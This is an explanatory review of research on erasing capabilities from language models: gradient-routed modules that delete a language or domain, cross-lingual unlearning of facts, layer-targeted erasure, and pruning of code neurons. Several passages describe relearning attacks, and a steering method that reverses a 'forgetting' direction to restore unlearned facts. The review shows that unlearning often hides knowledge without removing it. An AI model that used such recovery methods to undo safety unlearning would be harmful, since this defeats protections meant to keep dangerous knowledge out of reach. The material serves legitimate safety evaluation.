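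For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The researchers repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters and found that larger models consistently leaked less.

The researchers measured leakage without their usual correction for superficially high losses, so the model may be better at Spanish after the deletion than its loss suggests, and the true leakage may be higher. The trend with model size also has more than one possible cause. Every model had 64 Spanish neurons per layer, which is an eighth of the neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest, and the larger models also trained on more text.

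### Why unlabelled Spanish ends up in the Spanish part

Nothing in step 5 directs unlabelled Spanish to the forget parameters. Cloud and colleagues explain its absorption there by the way a network learns from its errors. Training on labelled text first builds features in the forget parameters, such as neurons that recognise Spanish verb endings. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, these neurons are active and help to predict it, which leaves little error for the other weights to learn from. The active neurons receive most of the update and become better at Spanish, so the effect is stronger for the next story.

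This explanation requires the forget part to be switched on when the unlabelled text comes in. An older design called DEMix doesn't ensure this, because it has separate modules for forget and retain text and only one is active at a time. Cloud and colleagues tested it on the stories about trees and forests. If any forget stories were unlabelled, deleting the forget module did not raise the forget loss, because the retain module had learned from the unlabelled stories by itself.

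Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, gave it unseen stories in both languages without masking, and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the network. They divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights to make the small Spanish part and the large English part comparable. Spanish stories would mainly have changed the forget parameters, while English stories would mainly have changed the retain parameters.

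The evidence is weaker for the retain parameters, where it matters most. English stories would have changed them only slightly more than Spanish stories would. From this alone, one would expect a good deal of Spanish to leak into them, but the measured leakage was tiny. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, and leave this for later work.

The experiment also made absorption easy in one respect. The unlabelled Spanish was a random sample of the same translated stories as the labelled Spanish, so features learned from one suited the other. On the web, a classifier would tend to miss different kinds of Spanish from those it catches, such as short quotations, slang without accents and sentences that switch language halfway. The forget parameters might be less useful for predicting those.

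### What the relearning figures measure

SGTM's relearning results come from a different experiment, in which Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match a model that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
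|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, SGTM removed biology as thoroughly as filtering did. Its slight lead over the simple filter is probably because the SGTM model is weaker overall. When the researchers compared SGTM with a filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the two needed about the same number of steps. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that it had erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

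Spanish might be easier to relearn than biology was. Biology articles cannot change the embedding table in the default version of SGTM, but Spanish stories could change it, so the erased model starts with embeddings that already suit Spanish text. Running the same relearning attack on the Spanish model and its oracle would test this, and would take little compute at 64 million parameters.

### Modules for several domains

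SGTM reserves one part of the model for one thing to forget. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable parts. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small groups of neurons to the feed-forward network in every layer, with one group, or module, for each domain. The output of the layer is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

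*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, which is always on. The other *E*<sub>*i*</sub> are the modules, and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, text from a special domain such as virology passes through the core and the virology module. This text always trains the module, but it trains the core only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. General text always trains the core, and in a fifth of cases a random module is also switched on so that the core performs consistently whichever modules are present later.

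Letting the core learn from special text improves general performance but makes removal less complete. Roland and colleagues varied the probability of this learning from 0 to 1 on a set of children's stories. They scored each model by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches an ordinary one halfway through training. As the probability rose, the score on general stories increased from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on topics meant to be removed also increased, from 0.69 to 0.89.

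The next table compares GRAM's results on these stories with those of filtering and of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training. The model had 26 million parameters and four removable topics, such as alien encounters. The last column gives the score after a brief relearning attack.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
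| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column and needs one training run instead of five. The removed topics still score high with both methods, presumably because a story about aliens uses much the same English as any other story. A foreign language overlaps less with the rest of the data, so removing it should lower the score further.

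For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added four special domains of 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Averaged over five configurations, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. The four modules also combined well, and with all of them on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible configurations.

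A simpler method did equally well on most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adapter for each special domain. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be detached, so someone could add Spanish to an English model this way and remove it whenever they liked. But the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, and earlier work suggests that they may be too small to absorb a lot of new material.

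GRAM's advantage appeared when labels were missing. In tests on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers removed half of all labels and let every module learn from the unlabelled text. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size.

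### The module for code

GRAM comes closest to removing a language with its Lisp module. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to stand in for a niche or proprietary codebase because it is rare compared with mainstream programming languages. Lisp made up 0.25% of the training text. Code in other programming languages made up 14.9% and went into the core, so deleting the module removes Lisp but not programming in general. Each module had 49 million parameters. The researchers sampled Lisp at four times the standard rate and the other domains at three times.

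The headline results average over the domains, so they provide little evidence about Lisp alone. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Lisp counted as a removed domain in four of the five configurations and as a kept one in the fifth. In the test with half the labels missing, it had a quarter of the weight in the score of 0.60. Good results for the three scientific subjects could hide a poor one for Lisp. Lisp might well be the hardest of the four to remove, since a core trained on 2.4 billion tokens of other code has already learned much of what Lisp requires.

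The same applies to the scaling experiment, which covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers kept virology and removed the other three domains, including Lisp. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and the score on the removed domains fell as the models grew. But that score is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work that the larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

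The larger models also resisted relearning better, but the attack used about half a million tokens per domain at every model size. That was 1.3% of the domain's original text for the 800-million-parameter model but only about 0.2% for the largest. The relearning attack on Korean described earlier used 8 million tokens on a far smaller model.

### What the developer has to decide in advance

With either method, the developer must choose the language before training starts, so a model with only a Spanish module offers no way to take out Thai. GRAM can hold more than one module. On the children's stories it still worked with 20, though the separation weakened somewhat as modules were added. To make every language removable, a developer would need labelled text and a module for each.

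Closely related languages are a particular risk, because absorption isn't limited to the target language. If "Oregon" moves towards the place reserved for "California", unlabelled Portuguese may move into a module for Spanish and be lost when that module is removed. The biology experiment suggests this could happen. After SGTM had removed biology, the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment was equivalent to that of an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. When only the biology articles were filtered out of the training data, the loss was equivalent to just 7% less compute. Labelling some Portuguese as text to keep should reduce the damage, but the Spanish experiment had only two languages and could not test this.

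The developer also has to decide how well the model should know the language before it is removed. In the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that even before the deletion, a model trained with the strict version of SGTM did no better on biology than an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version reduced the compute gap to 30% but deleted biology less thoroughly. A company that wanted to offer the same model with and without Spanish would face the same trade-off.

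These results come from models far smaller than today's commercial ones, and the researchers measured prediction loss instead of performance on real tasks. They also haven't shown what happens when a developer trains such a model further on conversations to make it a chatbot. If those conversations included Spanish and every weight could learn from them, the part of the model that stays might learn some Spanish. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

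Neither method can help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, because its Spanish is spread over weights it also uses for other languages. Its owner would have to train a new model or fall back on unlearning.

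## Do facts learned in a language disappear with it?

Facts learned in a language probably survive its removal if they also appeared in the model's training data in another language. Multilingual models seem to store much of their knowledge in a form shared across languages, so a model that lost its Chinese could still give many of the same answers in English. Facts that appeared only in Chinese text are more likely to be lost. Nearly all the evidence is indirect, because most of the relevant experiments delete facts rather than languages.

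### Asking for a fact in another language

Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one language, then asked it for those facts in five languages. A separate model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, on a scale up to 100. After learning the facts in English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 in English but only 11 in German and 14 in Chinese.

When the researchers asked in German and told the model to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently understand the German question and find the fact, but it usually failed to put the answer into German. For Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions, the gain was 27 to 30 points.

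Skow and colleagues found a similar pattern in three model families that they fine-tuned in 27 languages. Fine-tuning raised the probability the models gave to the correct answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the fine-tuning language. The average gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when both were. Retrieving a fact therefore seems to depend less on the language than expressing it does.

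### Forgetting in one language and asking in another

Xiang and colleagues then trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of the authors, using one language at a time. The table shows how the score changed for questions about those authors in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
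|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts learned in German or Turkish, a small one on facts learned in Russian, and none on facts learned in Chinese. The researchers attribute this to shared scripts, related languages and the large amount of English in the training data. The table hardly supports their claim that unlearning in Chinese also transfers well. The smaller differences are uncertain, since the margin of error reaches 13 points.

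The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the English question leads to the same internal concepts as the Turkish one, even when the model can't answer in English. Across language pairs, unlearning also tended to transfer more when the model gained more from answering in the language in which it had learned the facts (a correlation of 0.50).

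This is weaker evidence of shared storage than it first appears. The training rewarded the model for declining to answer, which it could do without deleting anything. The languages may share only the mechanism that leads from a question to a refusal.

In one example from Skow and colleagues, even two ways of writing Hindi did not share that route. They used Hindi questions in Latin letters to train a model to forget which genre a fictitious author writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. The answer was in Hindi script both times, so only the script of the question differed.

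The result also depends on the unlearning method. Gradient difference overshot, as it had with Korean, making correct answers in other languages less likely on average than in a model that had never learned the facts. Even so, about 29% of the other languages kept more than a tenth of their access to the facts. With RMU, which scrambles hidden states, 82% did.

If forgetting spreads through shared representations, those representations should predict where it spreads. Skow and colleagues tested this by measuring how much closer a sentence's hidden state is to its translation's than to any other sentence's in the second language. They used these differences to choose three of six languages for unlearning. Models then had 7.8% to 27.3% less access to the facts in the other three languages than they did after unlearning in an average choice of three. For one of the three models, however, reusing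 the three languages that had worked best on an earlier set of facts did at least as well.

### Subspace projection in two dimensions

A more direct way to check whether languages share stored facts is to split the weights that encode a fact into a part that all languages use and a part that only one language uses. Subspace projection then deletes one part and leaves the other.

Imagine that a model has only two dimensions. All languages use the horizontal direction for a certain fact, and only Spanish uses the vertical one. The model encodes the fact as (3, 2) for Spanish and (3, 0) for English. Projection takes a vector *w* and removes everything that points along a chosen direction *u* of length 1:

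*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *u*)*u*

The product *w* · *u* is how far *w* extends along *u*. For Spanish, *w* = (3, 2), and the horizontal direction is *u* = (1, 0), so *w* · *u* = 3. Subtracting the horizontal part of *w* leaves (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2).

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Shared direction removed | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Spanish direction removed | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

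Removing the shared direction takes most of the fact away from both languages. Removing the Spanish direction changes only Spanish.

In a real model, the method finds the directions from data. It compares the weight changes from training on a fact with those from training on unrelated tasks, and keeps the directions specific to the fact. Repeating this in several languages gives one set of directions per language. The overlap between the sets is the shared subspace, and the part of each language's set at right angles to that overlap is the language's residual.

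### A shared part and a part for each language

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, two researchers applied this method, which they had developed, to facts about invented authors. They used English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters.

Removing the shared subspace made the model lose the facts in every language, but it otherwise kept working well. Removing one language's residual made the model lose the facts mainly in that language, along with a little of its general performance there. Its performance in the other languages hardly changed. Neither removal erased a language, since the model could still answer other questions in all of them.

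The second result suggests that removing the Spanish direction would stop the model from recalling the fact in Spanish. The two-dimensional example doesn't predict this, because there the removal makes the Spanish vector identical to the English one, so the fact should still be available in Spanish. A language apparently needs its own small part to express a fact, even if the shared part is intact. This fits the finding that models can often retrieve a fact when asked in German but fail to state it in German.

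The researchers also ran the method on one language at a time, without separating the shared part. The next table shows the results of unlearning the facts only in English in Aya-23, a multilingual model. Forget quality is a p-value, and the researchers count anything above 0.1 as successful forgetting. The last column gives the score on general tests as a share of the original model's.

| Asked in | Forget quality | General performance kept |
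|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 92% |
| Italian | 0.263 | 88% |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 81% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 0.153 | 81% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.149 | 78% |
| Chinese | 0.046 | 54% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 65% |

After unlearning in English, the model also forgot the facts in languages written in Latin letters, but forgetting stayed below the threshold in Chinese and Hindi script. Writing the same language in Latin letters was enough to cross the threshold, so script explains part of the difference between Chinese and English here. The paper describes the damage to general performance as minimal, but the model lost nearly half of its score in Chinese. Unlearning in Chinese worked worse, reducing the model's general performance in English by 43% without making it forget the facts in English.

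The p-values make sense only as a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. The paper describes them as a comparison with the original model, but then a high value would mean that nothing had changed, and the original models have p-values close to zero. On this reading, a value above 0.1 means that the test found no clear difference from a model that never learned the facts, which doesn't prove that the facts are gone.

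### Which layers hold a fact

If facts sit in the middle layers, where languages overlap most, changing those layers should affect every language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* tested this by changing one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on exam questions in several languages. They then used RMU, with training text only in English, Spanish and Portuguese, to remove high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. The table gives accuracy in percent.

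| Layer changed | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 68 | 84 | 58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 63 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 49 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 56 |
| 30 | 86 | 69 | 84 | 58 |

Changing layer 9 or 16 also removed the chemistry answers in German, although the training had used no German. Changing layer 30, close to the output, did not remove them even in English. The method was less successful on Qwen2.5-7B, where chemistry accuracy stayed between 11% and 26% depending on the language.

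For comparison, the researchers applied gradient ascent to all layers, including runs that used only English or only Hindi. Forgetting spread unevenly between languages. No setting worked well, because strong settings ruined the model and weak ones failed to remove the chemistry knowledge.

The row for layer 2 is the closest to an experiment on losing a language, although it wasn't intended as one. The model could no longer answer history and law questions in German, Hindi or Italian, and it answered only 10% in French, but it still answered 63% in English. The training had protected history and law in English, Spanish and Portuguese and left the other languages unprotected. The knowledge therefore survived the loss of German, but the fine-tuning had taught the model the same subjects in English, so this doesn't show what happens to a fact known only in German.

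The low scores also don't prove that the model has lost the chemistry facts. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score near zero suggests the model no longer gives a usable answer. Before fine-tuning, the same model got only 12% of the English chemistry questions right, so the score evidently depends a good deal on the form of the answer.

The researchers argue from logit lens readings that the facts were really removed. After RMU changed the middle layers, the probability the lens showed for correct chemistry answers fell to about 1% in English and Hindi. But RMU scrambles the states that the logit lens reads, so this probability would be low even if the facts remained. Models treated with RMU relearned Korean quickly, and they might relearn chemistry quickly too.

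### Restoring forgotten facts

Xiang and colleagues found that much of what their models had "forgotten" was still there. Hidden states before and after unlearning differed little in the early and middle layers, but clearly in the later layers. The states also didn't return to what they had been before the model learned the facts, although one would expect them to if the facts had really been removed.

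They then looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to forgetting in general, and tried to reverse it:

1. Take the model that knows all the authors and make a copy forget a few authors who are not in the original forget set.
2. Ask both models the same English questions about those authors. In each layer, record the difference between their hidden states and scale it to length 1. Call this vector *g*.
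3. Run the model that forgot the original authors, and replace the hidden state *h* in three neighbouring layers with *h* − *α*|*h*|*g*, where |*h*| is the length of *h*.

With *α* = 0.5, the second term is half as long as the hidden state, so this is a large change. It recovered more than half of the lost English score in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% of the unlearned knowledge in Gemma2-9B. Random vectors of the same length had a much smaller effect.

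The vector came from questions about other authors, so it can't have supplied the missing answers. Although those questions were all in English, the vector also restored part of the score in the other four languages, especially Chinese. The forgetting that spread between languages therefore seems to have been largely a shared signal to withhold the answer. The researchers tuned the vector's strength on the forgotten facts themselves, so their figures are an upper limit on what an attacker could recover with this method.

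Given these results, it is risky to assume that a model has lost a fact because it fails to answer a question about it. A model that appears to have lost both its Chinese and the facts it learned in Chinese may still contain those facts.

### Culture and reasoning

Cultural knowledge is harder to separate from a language than facts about invented authors, because proverbs, manners and family terms are closely tied to the language people use for them. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a culture without being specific to its language. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text on six cultures, associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The text includes idioms, survey answers about values, poetry and examples of polite refusals.

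They first ran LAPE, the standard entropy method, on Wikipedia text to find language-specific neurons. They then applied the same calculation to the cultural texts and kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on a few cultures. Finally, they removed from each culture's list any neurons also listed for that culture's language. Across four models, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

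Erasing Persian by switching off its language-specific neurons would leave more than half of the neurons for Persian culture active. Those neurons might still be of little use, since some cultural knowledge, such as proverbs, is hard to express without the language. The share also depends on the 1% quotas, because a culture neuron that narrowly misses the list for the Persian language counts as purely cultural. A larger quota for language neurons would probably lower the share.

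Reasoning seems easier to separate from a language than culture is. The models that Wang, Lange and colleagues tested solved Hindi puzzles better when they reasoned in Latin letters than in Hindi script. Losing the ability to write Hindi might therefore do little harm to their reasoning, as long as they could still read the question.

### What would survive the loss of Chinese

None of these studies was designed to test which facts remain after a language is erased, so any answer is an inference. If a developer removed Chinese from a model and kept English, the model would almost certainly retain the boiling point of water, because that fact appears many times in its English training data. Even if some of that knowledge came from Chinese pages, the model could still retrieve it through English.

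A fact that the model has read only in Chinese, such as the name of a village school, is more likely to be lost. When Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in Chinese, it scored 82 in Chinese and 8 in English. Asking in English and telling the model to answer in Chinese added 11 points, but erasing Chinese would remove that option. Facts learned in Chinese were also harder to retrieve in other languages than facts learned in English. Most facts learned only in Chinese would therefore be inaccessible in English after the erasure, although many already were before it.

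Xiang and colleagues caution that facts taught by fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, where the same fact often appears many times in different wordings. A better test would be to train a small model on English and Chinese, include some invented facts only in the Chinese text, erase Chinese, and ask for those facts in English. Retraining the model on Chinese text about other subjects, known as a relearning attack, could then show whether the facts come back with the language.

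The method of erasure should also matter. Banning Chinese characters from the output leaves every fact in the weights, whereas a model trained without Chinese text never learns facts that appear only in Chinese. If a developer suppresses Chinese and then distils the model into a new network, the new network would probably learn the boiling point of water from English sentences but miss the name of a school mentioned only in Chinese.

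## Can coding, or a single programming language, be erased?

Deleting the neurons that respond mainly to code can remove most of a model's ability to predict code, but it does moderate damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. Erasing one programming language, such as Python, while keeping another, such as Java, is harder because programming languages share more of the network with each other than code shares with prose. The main experiments on both goals measure the damage but don't test whether retraining could restore the lost ability, so they can't show that any coding ability is permanently gone.

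Erasing coding and erasing a single programming language need different retain sets. For coding, the retain set is ordinary text, and the erasure has failed if the model can still write Java. A developer who wants to erase only Python has to put Java, C# and the other programming languages in the retain set, and the model should not get worse at programming in general.

### Pruning the neurons that respond to code

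Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, a simple way to damage one ability more than the others. They applied it to Meta's OPT and Galactica, EleutherAI's Pythia and the older RoBERTa, in sizes up to about 7 billion parameters. All of these are now several generations old. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sample of code and a sample of general text through the model, and record the activation *z* of every neuron on each token.
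2. Calculate each neuron's importance *I* for each sample. The measure that worked most reliably was the average of |*z*|, the activation without its sign.
3. Score each neuron by the ratio of the two: score = *I*<sub>code</sub> / (*I*<sub>text</sub> + *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Set the weights of the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons to zero, then return to step 1 with the pruned model.

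A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on text scores about 6. Another with 1.2 on code and 1.0 on text scores only 1.2, so it is deleted later, even though it is twice as active on code. The researchers recalculate the scores after every step because other neurons may take over the function of the deleted ones.

The pruning left the embedding table and the output layer unchanged to avoid banning any words, so a pruned model can still read and write every token that appears in a program.

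### What the pruned models lost

The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the documents labelled as coming from the code-sharing site GitHub. The forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages. When the largest OPT model had lost 35% of its accuracy on code, it had also lost about 5% of its accuracy on general text. By the time it had lost 80% on code, it had lost about 20% on general text. All these percentages are relative to the original model's accuracy at predicting the next token.

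The trade-off is similar when measured by perplexity. When pruning had raised this model's perplexity on code to 64 times its original value, its perplexity on general text had doubled. Loss therefore rose by about 4.2 on code and 0.7 on text. The increase on text is large, given that the model is supposed to keep that ability. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, which started with a text loss of 2.52, the same increase would raise perplexity from about 12 to 25.

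Early experiments with the method measured this trade-off as a single percentage, called separability, from a plot of accuracy on code against accuracy on general text. Separability is 0% if both fall at the same rate, as they roughly do when someone deletes neurons at random, and would be 100% if all the accuracy on code disappeared before any of the accuracy on text. Larger OPT and Galactica models reached about 65% to 75%, and smaller ones about 45% to 65%. The true values may be a little higher, because the general text in those experiments still contained some code.

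This kind of pruning may damage newer models more. When Pochinkov and Schoots used it to make LLaMA-2-7B less toxic, two steps that each removed 0.5% of the feed-forward and attention neurons broke the model. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell to zero, and its perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the pruning removed a few critical neurons in the feed-forward layers.

They also hypothesise that pruning is more likely to remove an ability than to hide it, but they didn't test this because retraining large models is expensive. They leave open whether the pruned models lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

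### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned attention neurons, the individual numbers that an attention head passes on. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest gap they reached between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. A larger gap means the pruning was more selective.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
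|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

In three of the four models, the feed-forward neurons are more specialised. Removing whole attention heads was the least selective option, with gaps of only 15 to 19 points on a related measure that ignores the 50 most common tokens. The early experiments also suggested that feed-forward layers are more specific to a task and attention heads more general.

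Pythia is the exception, and the researchers suggest this is because it is the only one of these models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make code harder to separate. The models also differ in their training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Five attention heads

A study from 2026 seems to contradict this. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report that some abilities depend on a handful of attention heads. They looked for these heads by measuring what happens without them:

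1. Switch off a random subset of heads and measure the model's accuracy on 100 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.
2. Repeat this 100 or 200 times with different subsets, so that every head is off about equally often.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were off, and that pushes the estimated effect of most heads to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones the task needs.

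Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so picking five by testing heads one at a time would take 5,120 evaluations. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers switched off the top five heads for code. The general tests cover common sense, reading and knowledge. The last column shows the change on school mathematics after they switched off the top five heads for mathematics instead.

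| Model | MBPP | General tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.7 | −0.7 | −40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −1.0 | −40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −6.9 | −1.2 | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −36.0 | −2.2 | −23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −34.9 | −3.7 | −60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −49.0 | −1.8 | −31.7 |

Code depends on a few heads in the Qwen models but much less so in the Llama models, where mathematics is far more concentrated. Even in the exhaustive search on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads it found lowered the MBPP score by only 20 points. In Bair and colleagues' results for code in Qwen, the smallest model lost the most, which doesn't fit their conclusion that abilities are more localised in larger models.

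The apparent contradiction with selective pruning may arise because the two studies measured different things. A program fails if one important token is wrong, so accuracy on programming problems can collapse while next-token prediction gets only slightly worse. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.99 writes 50 tokens without a mistake about 60% of the time, but at 0.95 it does so only about 8% of the time. The studies also chose heads differently, one by how active they are on code and the other by how much the score drops without them.

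Bair and colleagues first set aside the heads that several tasks depend on, which they call universal heads. Some of these matter more for code than the heads in the table. In Qwen2.5-14B, switching off one universal head in the first layer lowered the average score on MBPP and HumanEval, another set of Python problems, by 44.5 points. The mathematics score fell by 19.7 points and the general test score by only 1.9. For a developer who wants to erase coding and doesn't mind losing some mathematics, this head would be a better target than many code-specific ones.

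The most important universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B are less useful for erasure. Switching off one of them lowered scores by 63.4 points on code, 81.3 on mathematics and 37.9 on the general tests. On MBPP, the model then answered every problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime.

The heads are necessary for coding but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only the heads specific to a task and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. The rest of what it needs for programming is therefore elsewhere in the network, and remains there when the coding heads are ablated. Both sets of problems are in Python, so the study can't show whether the same heads matter for Java.

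### Keeping mathematics

Erasing coding while keeping mathematics is a stricter test than erasing coding while keeping general text, because coding and mathematics both require step-by-step reasoning with symbols and numbers. *Reveal and Release* (2025) chose school mathematics as its retain set for this reason, citing evidence that the two tasks activate overlapping neurons. It also had the model write its own forget set, because labelled examples of a skill are scarce. The model produced 1,009 different answers from the MBPP exercises, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original data.

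Li and colleagues, who proposed Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection, saw this overlap in single neurons. They examined two neurons in a small Gemma model that were highly active on programming keywords and brackets, and found that both were also active on numbers. Deleting such neurons would damage arithmetic along with code.

Mathematics and code are easier to tell apart from the activations of a whole layer than from single neurons. In most layers of Llama-3-8B, the average activation patterns for mathematics and code prompts are almost at right angles to each other. Key Space Detection used such differences to cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%, for most of the skills tested. As with languages, though, the method only makes the model refuse to answer and leaves the ability intact.

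### Removing one programming language

Pruning separates Python from other code less well than it separates code from text. In the early experiments, separability was about 20% to 35% in the larger models and 0% to 20% in the smaller ones, where pruning was sometimes hardly more selective than deleting neurons at random. Pochinkov and Schoots also found Python harder to separate from other code than code from text. Their sample of mixed code apparently still included Python, which would make Python and other code look less separable than they are.

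*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* comes closest to an experiment on erasing one programming language. The researchers used LAPE, the entropy method for finding language-specific neurons, on English Wikipedia and on GitHub files in 11 languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. They selected the same number of neurons for each language, about 400 by default. They then switched off one language's neurons and measured perplexity on all 12 languages, including English.

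This mostly worked in Llama-3.1-8B, a general model. Switching off 400 neurons noticeably raised perplexity in the target language and had a negligible effect on the others. For most languages, the gap between the target and the others grew with the number of neurons switched off. It stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML, so Python would be a better candidate for erasure in this model than Java.

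The method largely failed in CodeLlama 7B, a version of LLaMA-2 that Meta had trained further on large amounts of code. Switching off a programming language's neurons hardly changed the model's perplexity on that language. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of all feed-forward neurons, sometimes harmed other languages more than the target. Of the 12 languages, only English had neurons of its own that clearly affected it. The researchers suspect that the extra training on code caused programming languages to share neurons, although they compared only two models.

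The result for English is the opposite of what studies of natural languages find, where English is the hardest to isolate. Here, English is the only natural language, alongside 11 programming languages.

To see why C# and Java are so hard to isolate, the researchers compared the models' hidden states for 581 code snippets, each written in seven languages. They counted how often a snippet was more similar to its own translation than to any other snippet. C# matched the other languages best overall, closely followed by Java and the other C-family languages. Python had fewer close matches, and its best one was JavaScript.

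They also used the logit lens to see which tokens are most probable at the middle layers when a model translates code. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, these tokens included words such as "range" and "until", which come from Python, Go, Ruby or English and aren't keywords in Java or Rust. The model seems to represent the loop as a general idea before it produces Rust's notation. That idea would remain if only Rust's notation were erased, and it couldn't be erased without damaging the model's handling of loops in every language.

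The neurons specific to one programming language are mostly in the last three of the 32 layers, where the model turns its hidden state into tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has more of these neurons than CodeLlama, which is consistent with its better results. Switching them off probably affects a model's ability to write Python more than its ability to read it.

These ablations measured perplexity on existing files, so it is unclear whether the model could still write a working program in the target language. Removing GRAM's Lisp module would be a more direct test, but the GRAM results are averages over several domains.

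### Forgetting a program without forgetting how to program

Most research on unlearning code has the narrower goal of making a model forget particular programs because they are copyrighted or insecure. This research shows how easily such unlearning also damages a model's general coding ability.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained CodeLlama 7B on 100 code files until it had memorised them, then tried to make it forget them. They tested forgetting by giving the model the first half of a file and comparing its continuation with the real second half. Four existing methods reached a forgetting score of about 90%, but the model lost more than 60% of its general coding ability. It refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced programs with broken syntax.

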